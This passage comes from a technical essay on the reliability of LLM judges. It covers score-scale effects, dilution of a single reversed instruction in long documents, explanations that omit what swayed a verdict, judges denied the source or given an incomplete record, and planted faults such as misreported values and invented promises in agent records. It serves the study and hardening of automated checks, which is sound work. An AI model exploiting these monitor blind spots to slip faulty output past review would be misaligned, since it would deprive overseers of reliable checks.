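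- **Scoring against a reference.** The judge also receives a source or model answer, as it must to check a rewrite against its protocol.

Even with a reference, the rubric can make the right verdict impossible. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the judge is to give 1 for an exact match with the reference, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise, and the pass threshold is 0.5. A faithful paraphrase of the chest-tightness rule isn't an exact match, so it gets 0.5. The "Administer" version has the same drug, participants and symptom, so a judge could reasonably give it 0.5 too. If it does, no threshold can separate the two, however well the judge understands both sentences. People copy examples like this one, even though it is meant to show developers the format.

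### Why the number has no fixed unit

Unlike a measurement in milligrams, a judge's score of 85 has no fixed meaning outside the prompt and model that produced it, because the model's training doesn't set how many points to deduct for an error of a given severity.

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the numeric range in the prompt. GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on 13 scales, and the researchers converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Tasks that call for an overall judgement, such as rating writing, were more affected than tasks with a checkable answer.

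Scores moved most on scales with unusual endpoints. On average, 16% of scores moved by more than 10 points on a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A plausible reason is that judges tend to give round numbers, and a "7" for an excellent answer on the second scale is equivalent to only 80 out of 100. Some of the movement on ordinary scales is probably variation between runs. On one benchmark, a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 29% of scores in the main experiment and 14% in a follow-up.

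Even the choice between common scoring scales affects how closely an LLM judge agrees with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement was highest on a 0–5 scale and lowest on a 0–10 scale, which many developers would pick by default.

### One altered sentence

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) measured how judges score a document against a copy with one altered sentence in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*. They took sentences from Wikipedia and altered each in one of three ways: inserting "not", replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article, or swapping "and" with "or". Each altered sentence had zero to nine unchanged sentences before it and zero to nine after it, so documents ranged from 1 to 19 sentences. The surrounding sentences came either from the same article or from an unrelated one. Seven models, three alterations,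 two kinds of context and 100 positions made 4,200 settings, each tested on at least 100 documents.

The prompt asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100. All seven models penalised negation most, swapped names less and and/or swaps least, in both kinds of context. The size of the penalties varied enormously, as two OpenAI models show:

| Measure | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) |
|---|---|---|
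| Average score for a single sentence against its negation | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between and/or swaps and negation, original context | 37 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Negated documents of 15–19 sentences scoring 90 or more | 16% | 99% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave scores close to 100 to almost all the 19-sentence documents whose middle sentence had been negated. A team that replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol and kept its threshold at 90 would go from blocking most of these documents to passing nearly all of them.

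The study measures how sensitive the scores are and has no correct scores to compare them with, so it doesn't show that the newer model understands negation less well. Its rubric reserves the top quarter of the scale for documents with nearly identical meaning, but also describes those documents as sharing the same subject, topic and core idea. Nineteen sentences about an airport arguably still fit that description when one of them is negated. GPT-5.6 Sol may be applying the rubric accurately, but a team would be wrong to treat a high score as evidence that a rewrite is safe.

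The low scores for single negated sentences need the same caution. The alteration always inserted the word "not", so the judges may have understood the reversal or merely reacted to a conspicuous word. Aksoy and colleagues say they can't tell which from their design. They didn't test reversals by antonym, such as replacing "withhold" with "administer".

Scores also depended on the surrounding text and the position of the change. Unrelated surrounding text raised scores in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points, perhaps because the altered sentence no longer clashed with the sentences around it. GPT-4o and Gemma 4, an open Google model, gave lower scores when the change came early in the document, by up to 5.3 and 6.0 points respectively. Position had little effect on the other models' scores.

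The wording of the rubric mattered more. Gemma 4 gave the same negated documents an average of 81 under the original rubric, 91 without the descriptions of the score bands, and 64 under a rubric that reserved the top level for "completely equivalent" texts. GPT-4o seems to have relied heavily on the bands, since 78% of its scores for negated documents fell on a boundary between two bands, such as 50 or 51.

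A fourth prompt was meant to make the score more objective. Gemma 4 listed the facts in each document as triples (subject, relation, object), and a program calculated how many triples the two lists shared. But the model extracted different triples from the same text in different runs, so identical documents averaged only 58. A perturbed pair outscored an identical pair of the same length 37–41% of the time. Scoring a few documents against themselves takes little effort and would expose this problem before anyone relied on the check.

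### The dilution calculation

Suppose a judge's score falls in proportion to the share of altered sentences. A document of k sentences with one reversal then scores

score = 100(k − 1)/k

| Sentences in the document | Score with one reversal | Passes at 90? | Passes at 95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 5 | 80 | no | no |
| 10 | 90 | yes | no |
| 20 | 95 | yes | yes |
| 100 | 99 | yes | yes |

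A document with one reversed instruction passes a threshold of 90 if it has ten or more sentences. In general, it passes a threshold of T if it has at least 100/(100 − T) sentences, so a 100-sentence document with one reversal passes even a threshold of 99. A 100-sentence protocol with ten reversed instructions scores 90 and still passes a threshold of 90.

Aksoy and colleagues used this formula as a reference line. When the context was original, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above the line on average at every length, so they were more lenient than the formula assumes. GPT-5.6 Sol gives a negated sentence on its own a score of 52. If a judge averaged that score with 100 for each unchanged sentence, a document with one negated sentence would pass a threshold of 90 once it had five sentences, since (4 × 100 + 52)/5 is 90.4.

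A judge doesn't have to average across sentences, so dilution isn't inevitable. GPT-4o scored below what the averaging formula predicts at nearly every length. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences, the formula gives 93 to 95, but only 16% of GPT-4o's scores for negated documents of that length reached 90. However, its scores were noisy at every length, and its average still rose as documents got longer.

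The obvious fix is to score each instruction separately and keep the lowest score, as a grounding check does with claims. All seven judges gave single negated sentences average scores between 18 and 52, far below any likely threshold. A team would still have to find out how the judge scores faithful paraphrases of single instructions, which Aksoy and colleagues didn't test, and allow for noise. When the judges scored the same single-sentence pair twice, they gave the same score only 19% to 70% of the time, depending on the model, and the two scores differed by 2.5 to 10.8 points on average.

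### Asking whether any statement conflicts

When an LLM judge is asked "How similar are these documents?", it may weigh one reversed statement against everything that stayed the same. Asking "Does any statement in one conflict with the other?" instead avoids this averaging, because one reversal is enough for a yes, however long the documents are.

Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put the second kind of question to GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model. They gave it the opening of a Wikipedia article and a passage that contained one false claim, either alone or among five true ones. The judge caught 85.3% of the false claims on their own and 84.3% among the others, so adding true claims had almost no effect on detection. But false alarms rose from 22 to 56 of 300 consistent passages as the number of claims grew from one to six, because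 each added claim is another chance for the judge to flag a conflict that isn't there. A full protocol also contains far more than six claims.

The result depends on how the question is worded. A second prompt, meant to be stricter, required the judge to establish that two claims covered the same entity, period and attribute and gave values that exclude each other. Its catch rate fell from 86.3% for a single claim to 52.0% for six, because the format made the judge examine just one pair of claims, and that pair was often consistent.

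Zahweh and colleagues also ran the first prompt on pairs of passages from documents and their altered revisions, and the judge missed about a fifth of the conflicts. Typically the two passages were identical except for one name or number, and the judge noted the difference but classed it as immaterial. This is worrying for medical text, where a single number is often the whole error. A prompt could state that any change of dose, unit, person or required action counts as material, but a team would need to test whether this works. The judge's stated confidence did not help in choosing which verdicts to review. On two sets of sentence pairs, it was between 0.85 and 0.99 for every conflict verdict, so the planned cut-off of 0.40 had no effect.

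A question about conflicts still passes a rewrite that drops a rule. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared ways of asking whether an answer is fully supported by a reference, with incomplete answers to be marked as partial. These are the shares of half-complete answers that GPT-4.1 recognised on a set of ambiguous questions:

| What the judge does | Half-complete answers recognised |
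|---|---|
| Checks each claim in the answer against the reference | 16% |
| Judges the answer as a whole | 46.5% |
| Checks whether the answer covers each claim in the reference | 87% |
| Does both claim-by-claim checks in one call | 61% |

Checking the answer's own claims was 96–98% accurate when the fault was a misconception that contradicted the reference, but it did badly here because every claim in a half-complete answer can be true. The combined prompt did worse than checking the reference alone, which suggests using two separate calls, though Zhang tested only single calls. The 87% is also inflated because the complete answers in this test were exact copies of the reference. When LLMs wrote the answers instead, the reference-side check marked most of the supposedly complete ones as incomplete.

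Sometimes the best question to ask a judge is what would happen to someone who acts on the text. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refused requests. In one example, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. An explanation that mentions only the assets is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again. When LLM judges were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they passed nearly every such explanation. A strong judge could tell the useful explanations from the others when asked whether acting on them would work. For a protocol, the equivalent question is whether staff who follow the rewrite would do what the original requires for every participant it covers.

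### Edits that should and shouldn't change the verdict

A team can test a judge by editing texts for which the team already knows the correct verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) introduces free software for this, developed at RAND, a US research organisation. The software makes two kinds of edit. "Label flips" rewrite a response so that the correct verdict reverses while the topic and structure stay the same. The other edits preserve the meaning while adding blank lines, spaces or indentation, paraphrasing the response, or changing its length. The software also submits exact duplicates to check whether the judge gives the same verdict each time.

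The team tried four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on two safety benchmarks and a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6. The figures are the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one:

| Test | FORTRESS (misuse) | HarmBench (harmful content) | PERSUADE (essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flip | 50% | 63% | not run |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 72% | 60% |
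| Layout changes, three versions | 72.5–82.5% | 50–62% | 35–52.5% |
| Exact duplicates | 83% | 68% | 37.5% |

Of these tests, the label flips are the closest to a reversed instruction. In FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on half of the flipped responses, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. Individual judges ranged from 30% to 70%.

Dev and colleagues instead emphasise that layout changes disrupted judges more than wording changes did, but the results for exact duplicates make this less convincing. On the essays, judges matched the expected score for only 37.5% of exact duplicates, which is no better than most of the layout results. Much of the apparent sensitivity to blank lines may therefore be disagreement with the expected score that existed before the text was edited. On HarmBench, the results for duplicates and layout changes do differ, but each test used only about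 ten samples per benchmark, so a few verdicts could account for the gap.

The harness also planted violations in 16 records of AI agents carrying out tasks. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each missed 2, while Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5. Gemini also raised false alarms on 4 of 16 records edited to comply. All these judges are at least a year old, and the samples are too small to rank them. The method is more useful than the scores, since a team can run the same edits on its own texts with its own judge. It should run the duplicates first to learn how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed.

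### Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

A judge's explanation can leave out something that affected its verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits* by attaching invented labels to pairs of answers, such as dating one 1950 and the other 2025, and then swapping the labels. On factual questions, the swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points in favour of whichever answer had the newer date, but none of its explanations mentioned the dates. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either.

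On the factual questions, two open models cited the dates more often, Gemma 3 in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 in 57%. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so citing the dates didn't remove the influence. On creative writing, even these two almost never mentioned the dates. The judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Explanations can also change when the verdict doesn't. When Tapwal and colleagues put false labels on two summaries, they found that five small open models gave very different reasons, even where the verdict stayed the same. It is believable that the labels changed the explanations, but not by as much as reported. By the paper's formula, the reported embedding distances of 0.75 to 0.81 imply cosine similarities of about −0.5 to −0.6. Two English explanations of the same comparison would almost never be that far apart.

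The proposed remedy makes the judge quote evidence for each criterion before it scores anything, then forbids it from adding new evidence. When researchers corrected the false labels, judges using this method changed their verdicts 5–22% of the time, compared with 76–85% for the basic prompt. Some of that stability comes from judges calling more ties. Most of the summaries were paraphrases of each other, and the evidence-first judges called 82–94% of such pairs a tie when they saw no labels, while the basic prompt produced almost no ties. A tie was the right answer for those pairs, but the test doesn't show that the method finds real faults.

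A judge can also flag a real fault for the wrong reason. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges reviewed answers that relied on clauses a later document had replaced. One judge flagged 35 of 42 such faults but gave the right reason, that the clause was no longer in force, for only about 4. Across the judges tested, the catch rate was 19 to 74 percentage points higher when any flag counted as a catch than when the reason also had to be right. A reviewer who is given the wrong reason may check it, find no problem and release the text.

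An LLM judge's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match its score, and software that reads only the score can't detect the mismatch. Dev and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 for the agent records because this happened often with Sonnet.

Explanations are still worth collecting if the prompt asks for evidence a reviewer can check. If a judge quotes "Withhold" from the protocol and "Administer" from the rewrite, a reviewer can confirm the conflict in seconds, even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the judge reached its verdict. When the judge finds no conflict, the reviewer has no similar evidence to confirm, so the explanation isn't a reason to skip comparing the texts.

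## What an LLM judge must be shown

A judge can quote "Withhold" from the protocol only if its prompt contains the protocol, and teams often leave such material out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that general-purpose judges usually receive the user's prompt and the answer, and that standard templates have no place for the policy the system had to follow or the tools it called. A more capable judge doesn't help when finding the fault requires the missing material.

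### Faults that leave the input unchanged

Suppose one trial protocol says to withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness. A second protocol, for a drug meant to relieve angina, says to administer it to those participants. An AI system rewrites both, and both rewrites say "Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness." The first rewrite is faulty and the second is correct, but a judge that receives only the rewrite gets the same prompt both times. If it flags that prompt with probability p, it catches the faulty rewrite with probability p and passes the correct one with probability 1 − p. Its balanced accuracy on the pair is

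[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 50%

A more capable model may have a different p, but the result is still 50%. Random sampling may make two calls return different verdicts, but the chance of a flag is the same for both rewrites. The argument applies to any judge whose verdict depends only on its prompt, but not to one that can search for the protocol or query a database, since that judge can fetch the missing text.

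The same thing happens when a judge reads an AI agent's final message but not the steps that led to it. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer-support desk where an agent looks up an order, checks whether it is eligible for a refund, acts and replies. Mohammadi took correct runs and planted one error in each. Four of the six error types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged.

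A judge built on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, read only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often. In all 151 pairs where it had judged both versions, its verdict, confidence and explanation were identical. The catch rate reflected only how often the judge flagged ordinary replies. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so any fault planted in a full-price refund had a good chance of being flagged. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that hosts the model, the catch rates fell to between 20% and 26%, and the judge still could not tell faulty runs from correct ones.

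When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. With that instruction, it flagged faulty runs 100 percentage points more often than their correct versions. The difference fell to 69 points when the model still saw every step but was told to judge only the reply.

The judge did not always use the evidence it was shown. In one type of error, the reply included an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no step involved a subscription. The step-checking judge caught one wording of the promise 8 times out of 8, but caught the other three wordings once in 42 attempts.

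These catch rates come from one small model and one simulated desk, but any model given the same input would fail to tell faulty cases from correct ones when the reply is unchanged. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found the same problem in judges of clinical agents. A team can test for it by running its judge on the correct version of every faulty example, since a catch rate means little without knowing how often the judge also flags correct versions.

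### What the judge's own knowledge adds

A judge's background knowledge from training also helps when a fault makes the text implausible on its own. A judge may well flag "40 g of simvastatin at night" without seeing the record, because no patient takes such a dose. But this knowledge is the same whichever protocol a rewrite came from, so the judge can't use it to tell the two "Administer" rewrites apart. Because trials usually stop a drug when chest symptoms appear, a judge might flag both, which would catch the first and raise a false alarm on the second. Relying on background knowledge works worst for protocols that depart from usual practice.

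Prior beliefs can also interfere with evidence that the judge does have. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked judges whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference. These are the shares of correct verdicts on a set of science questions:

| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference | Original reference | Plausible wrong reference |
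|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

Each wrong reference has its own baseline because the two tests used different sets of answers. The drop almost disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions but relied on their own answers when the reference contradicted them. Reasoning before the verdict seems to help. With random references on the same questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points and its reasoning version lost 14. GPT-5's small losses suggest that newer judges are much less prone to this problem, but a team whose protocol contradicts standard practice should still test for it.

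Prompting a judge to answer the question itself first can make its grading less accurate. When *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges use their own answers as references, they became less accurate on the questions they had answered wrongly. Kumar and colleagues may have accidentally triggered the same effect. Without any source, their judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw only the answer. They suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own answer and compare the given one with it, but the two prompts also differed in wording.

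### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source helps a judge by running the same judge, with the same instructions, with and without the source. In one example from RAGTruth, a user asked the average cost of adding a storey to a house. The AI system replied that its passages didn't give enough information to say. A judge that saw only this careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

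The clearest figures come from 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark for checking whether a document supports a claim. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the document and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. Claude Opus 4.8 costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document it scored 19 points below the lowest score any judge got with the document. The judges still did slightly better without the document than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because some unsupported claims are implausible on their own.

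The size of the gain is less certain on RAGTruth because it depends on how the passages a judge flags are matched to the marked errors. When a small language model did the matching, the judge caught 65% of errors without the source and 91% with it. When any overlap between the judge's quotations and an error counted as a match, it caught 95% without the source and 92% with it. The judge flagged so much of each answer that its quotations covered most of the errors anyway.

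Access to the source raised balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents only from 68.9% to 70.0%. On translations from English, the share of errors the judge caught fell by 7 percentage points for German and 11 for Russian when it had the English text.

Kumar and colleagues took their hypotheses from cybernetics, the study of control systems, and set a numerical threshold for each prediction in advance. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 met their thresholds. The gap between judges with and without the source was among those that held. Attempts to predict from theory how much each item would benefit mostly failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory.

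### Which parts of the source, and in what form

An LLM judge may not need the whole source. On 166 RAGTruth answers, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, caught 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source.

The judge still caught 87.0% of the errors when it had the source without the closest sentences, which makes that result less impressive. Those sentences mainly prevented false alarms, which nearly tripled when they were missing. With only those sentences, the judge raised 3.73 false alarms per correct answer, compared with 3.36 with the full source, and this small rise was enough for the prediction to miss its threshold. The counts are high partly because the judge ran three times on each answer and every complaint from any run counted.

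Selecting sentences this way can also hide omissions. If a rewrite drops the chest-tightness rule, none of its remaining claims may be close to that rule, so the selection can leave it out. The judge then gets the same input as if the protocol had never contained the rule, so by the earlier argument about unchanged inputs, it can't detect the omission. To check for dropped rules, a judge needs the full protocol or a list of its requirements.

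Showing an LLM judge the wrong source does more harm than adding irrelevant documents to the right one. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the judge raised 12.4 false alarms per correct answer with no source and 20.9 with passages from a different question. The share of errors it caught also rose, from 61% to 76%, because it complained about more text and some of the complaints happened to land on errors. With the right passages, it caught 92% of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per correct answer. Adding ten irrelevant documents to those passages lowered the catch rate by only about 5 points.

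Numbering the source sentences in the prompt and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per correct answer, while the catch rate fell by half a point. Asking the judge to restate a long source before judging a summary of it lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%.

#### Reference answers

Many teams already have a model answer for each test item and might give the judge that in place of the source. On news summaries, this was no better than giving it nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 632 sentences from summaries in FRANK, a collection with human labels for factual errors:

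| What the judge saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 93% | 80% | 56.5% |
| a correct reference summary | 95% | 85% | 55.2% |
| the article | 84% | 31% | 76.9% |
| the article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 61.8% |

Showing the judge a correct reference summary along with the article removed about three quarters of the improvement gained from showing the article alone. This is probably because two good summaries of an article select different facts. Comparing two short texts may be easier than searching an article, and a judge that compares the summaries will see a true sentence as unsupported if the reference leaves it out.

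The opposite happened on questions with a single right answer. A judge given the reference answer reached 91.9%, while one given the supporting text reached 85.2%. Giving it both was about 5 points better than giving it the text alone. Some of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference. A clinical team could therefore give a judge the one correct dose as a reference, but giving it an approved rewrite from an earlier project might cause it to reject good rewrites that are organised differently.

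### An entailment model with the same source

If the source matters more than the choice of judge, a much smaller model that has the source might do as well as a large one. Kumar and colleagues tested this by using a DeBERTa entailment classifier to compare the answer's claims with the source sentences and requirements. They recorded the results as a graph whose links represent relations such as support and conflict, then applied rules to find patterns such as a claim with no supporting sentence.

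On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph caught 92.7% of errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per correct answer, while the LLM judge caught 91.5% and raised 7.5. The graph seems to explain the high detection rate, because the same classifier caught only 64% of errors when it compared claims and sentences in pairs. Without the graph, the classifier typically rated claims that contained an error as almost certainly supported, giving them a median entailment probability of 0.986, compared with 0.995 for correct claims.

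The method failed on summaries. It flagged 96% of faulty summaries but also 92% of correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 52.2%, because the classifier treated paraphrases as unsupported. It is therefore a poor choice for checking rewritten protocols, since good rewrites deliberately use different words. It is a serious alternative to an LLM judge on text that stays close to its source, although both raise too many false alarms here to block text without a further check.

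### When the system acts on the judge's report

Some AI systems automatically revise their output when an LLM judge flags a problem. If the judge wasn't given the requirements, these revisions can introduce errors into correct text. Suppose the instructions require an answer entirely in lower case, and a judge that wasn't given them flags the missing capitals. The system then adds capitals, breaking a requirement that the original answer met.

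To measure this, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length, format or required keywords. Two open models wrote 1,080 responses and then revised them after receiving a report from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the responses met before and after. The team repeated the experiment on HaluEval questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems:

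| Feedback before one revision | Constraints met (IFEval) | Correct answers (HaluEval) | Correct solutions (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| report from a judge without the relevant material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| report from a judge with it | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| accurate report from the checking program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

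On IFEval, reports from the judge that lacked the constraints did far more harm than giving the models no report. The models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 when given its reports, but fixed 98 and broke 56 when only told to revise. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the models broke the other 146 while making changes elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses, the damage grew over three rounds, with the share of constraints met falling from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

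Simply asking a model to revise isn't a safe default either, since it was the worst option in the table on arithmetic. With IFEval, the models could reread the instruction and find something they had missed. They had nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation, and many models changed answers that were already right.

In the main IFEval experiment the judge saw only the response, which is harsher than most real setups. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the judge also saw the user's request, but with the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points, while simply asking for a revision raised it by 6 on the same responses. Results also got worse on all three tasks when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge and didn't have the material. When it had the material, results improved on all three, by 16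 points on HaluEval, and it was more useful than Gemini.

Any team that sends a judge's complaints back to the system should therefore check the revised text with something other than that judge, as the program did here. The team should also count what the revision broke. On IFEval, counting only the repaired faults would have made the uninformed judge look nearly as useful as the bare request to revise.

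### Records with gaps

Sometimes the only thing missing is one entry in a record that the judge relies on. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tested this with RFCs, the numbered technical specifications of the internet. Their publisher keeps an index of which RFC replaces which. The team took 48 replacements and asked questions of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this topic?"

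The faulty answers cited a document that a newer one had replaced. The correct answers included three kinds of control: some cited the newer document, some cited the old one as of a date before it was replaced, and some cited an older document that a newer one had updated but not replaced. The last kind tests whether a judge faults an answer whenever a newer related document exists.

The judge received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one had replaced the other. In some conditions it also received a line from the record giving the cited document's status. A catch counted only if the judge's stated reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one.

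With a correct record, Gemma 4 26B caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three judges caught all of them. A simple lookup in the record, with no language model, also catches all 48, so this result says little about the judges. The team then deleted half the replacements from the record, which made it list 24 replaced documents as "in force". These are the numbers of those 24 faults that each judge caught:

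| What the judge saw besides the two texts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| record: "in force" | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| record: "no replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| "in force", labelled as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 | 2 |
| "in force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 | 5 |

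This failure differs from the one with unchanged inputs, because the judges had enough evidence to catch most of these faults and did so without the record. With the record, they mostly passed the answers without comment. They also caught few faults when the record contained the true phrase "no replacement recorded", so the effect doesn't require a false statement. All four judges also caught fewer faults when the team deleted a different random half of the replacements, although 12 of the 24 faults were the same.

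The judges may have trusted the record because nothing in the prompt suggested it could be wrong. When the team added a reply option for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faults, so it had often detected the conflict. GPT-5.5 used it twice, Gemma three times and Claude never.

When warned that the record was incomplete, every judge except Gemma again caught most of the errors it had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. Of the 48 correct answers that cited an updated but still valid document, Gemini flagged 6 without the record, none with it, and 6 once the warning was added. GPT-5.5 flagged 8, 0 and 8, and Claude flagged 9, 4 and 7. The record was right about all of these documents, so the judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of weighing them against the record case by case.

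The texts alone cannot dependably replace a complete record, though. Every valid document that the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document, which suggests that the judges partly infer replacement from resemblance. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of the 15 replacements with clearly different titles, Gemini caught 11, Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. A contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes, so catch rates on legal documents could be much lower.

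Keeping the record out of the judge's prompt and running the lookup separately may work better. The lookup would catch the 24 faults whose replacements are still in the damaged record. Adding the faults each judge caught from the texts alone would bring the total to 47 of 48 for both Gemini and GPT-5.5, 41 for Claude and 37 for Gemma. When the judges received the damaged record directly, Gemini caught 25, GPT-5.5 and Claude 33 each, and Gemma 23. Separating the lookup would not remove the false alarms that judges raise from the texts on 6 to 9 of the 48 updated documents, so a person would need to review any document that the judge flags but the record lists as current.

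## Planted clinical errors: wrong actions and missing facts

A judge that has the source or the full record can still miss a fault in it. To measure how often, researchers plant one known fault in a copy of a verified record and have the judge assess each version separately. Two clinical studies from 2026 use this design. Ghafouri planted wrong actions in the records of AI agents that work in a hospital's computer system. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues altered notes of medical consultations, mostly by removing facts.

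### Scoring a judge on pairs

Paired discrimination compares a judge's verdict on each faulty version with its verdict on the matching correct version, so flagging everything does not raise the judge's score. The two studies use the term for different calculations.

Ghafouri counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty version, b₁₀, and those in which it flags only the correct version, b₀₁. With n pairs in total,

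Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

This equals the flag rate on faulty versions minus the flag rate on correct ones, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fox and colleagues instead use the share of pairs in which the faulty version gets the worse score, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For a judge that only passes or fails each text, their measure equals 0.5 + Δ/2, which is also its balanced accuracy on the pairs:

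| Judge | Faulty versions flagged | Correct versions flagged | Difference in flag rates | Share of pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flags half of everything at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Catches most faults, with some false alarms | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The conversion doesn't work for judges that return a score. Suppose a judge gives every correct note 10 and every faulty one 9. It ranks all the pairs correctly, but a rule that flags notes scoring 7 or less would catch nothing. Fox and colleagues therefore treat their measure as an upper limit on what a judge could do, because a judge in use is given one note with no paired version. They also report catch rates and false alarms on single notes.

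### Wrong actions in agent records

Ghafouri used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks that physicians wrote for AI agents on a simulated record system. In some, the agent must look up a patient's potassium level and order a replacement dose if it is low. Ghafouri added 15 medication tasks, ran two open models on the whole set, and kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Scripted runs filled the gaps, bringing the total to 193 correct records. Ghafouri then made 416 faulty copies of these records, with eight types of fault. Six open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, judged every version.

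These are the average results when the prompt told the judges to examine each step:

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the fault | Δ, final answer changed | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's actions as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

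When the prompt asked for an overall assessment instead, the answer-only judges again scored −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of correct records. A judge can only perform at chance when its input is the same for both versions. But the answer-only judges did no better when the fault changed the answer, probably because a wrong potassium level in a fluent reply looks the same as a correct one.

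Judges that saw everything reached a Δ of 0.75 across all the faults. Much of this came from the record system's responses. For values the agent had misreported, including those responses raised Δ by 0.64 from about zero, because without them the judge had nothing to compare the value with.

Giving the judge the agent's reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18, to 0.45. This may be because the judge is less likely to check a result that the agent has described confidently. A team that gives its judge the agent's reasoning should test whether the judge does better without it.

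With the full record, the judges did well at detecting wrong patients, doses, units and codes, with Δ between 0.83 and 0.93. But the planted doses were all ten times too high or too low, and a dose that is 20% too high might be much harder to notice.

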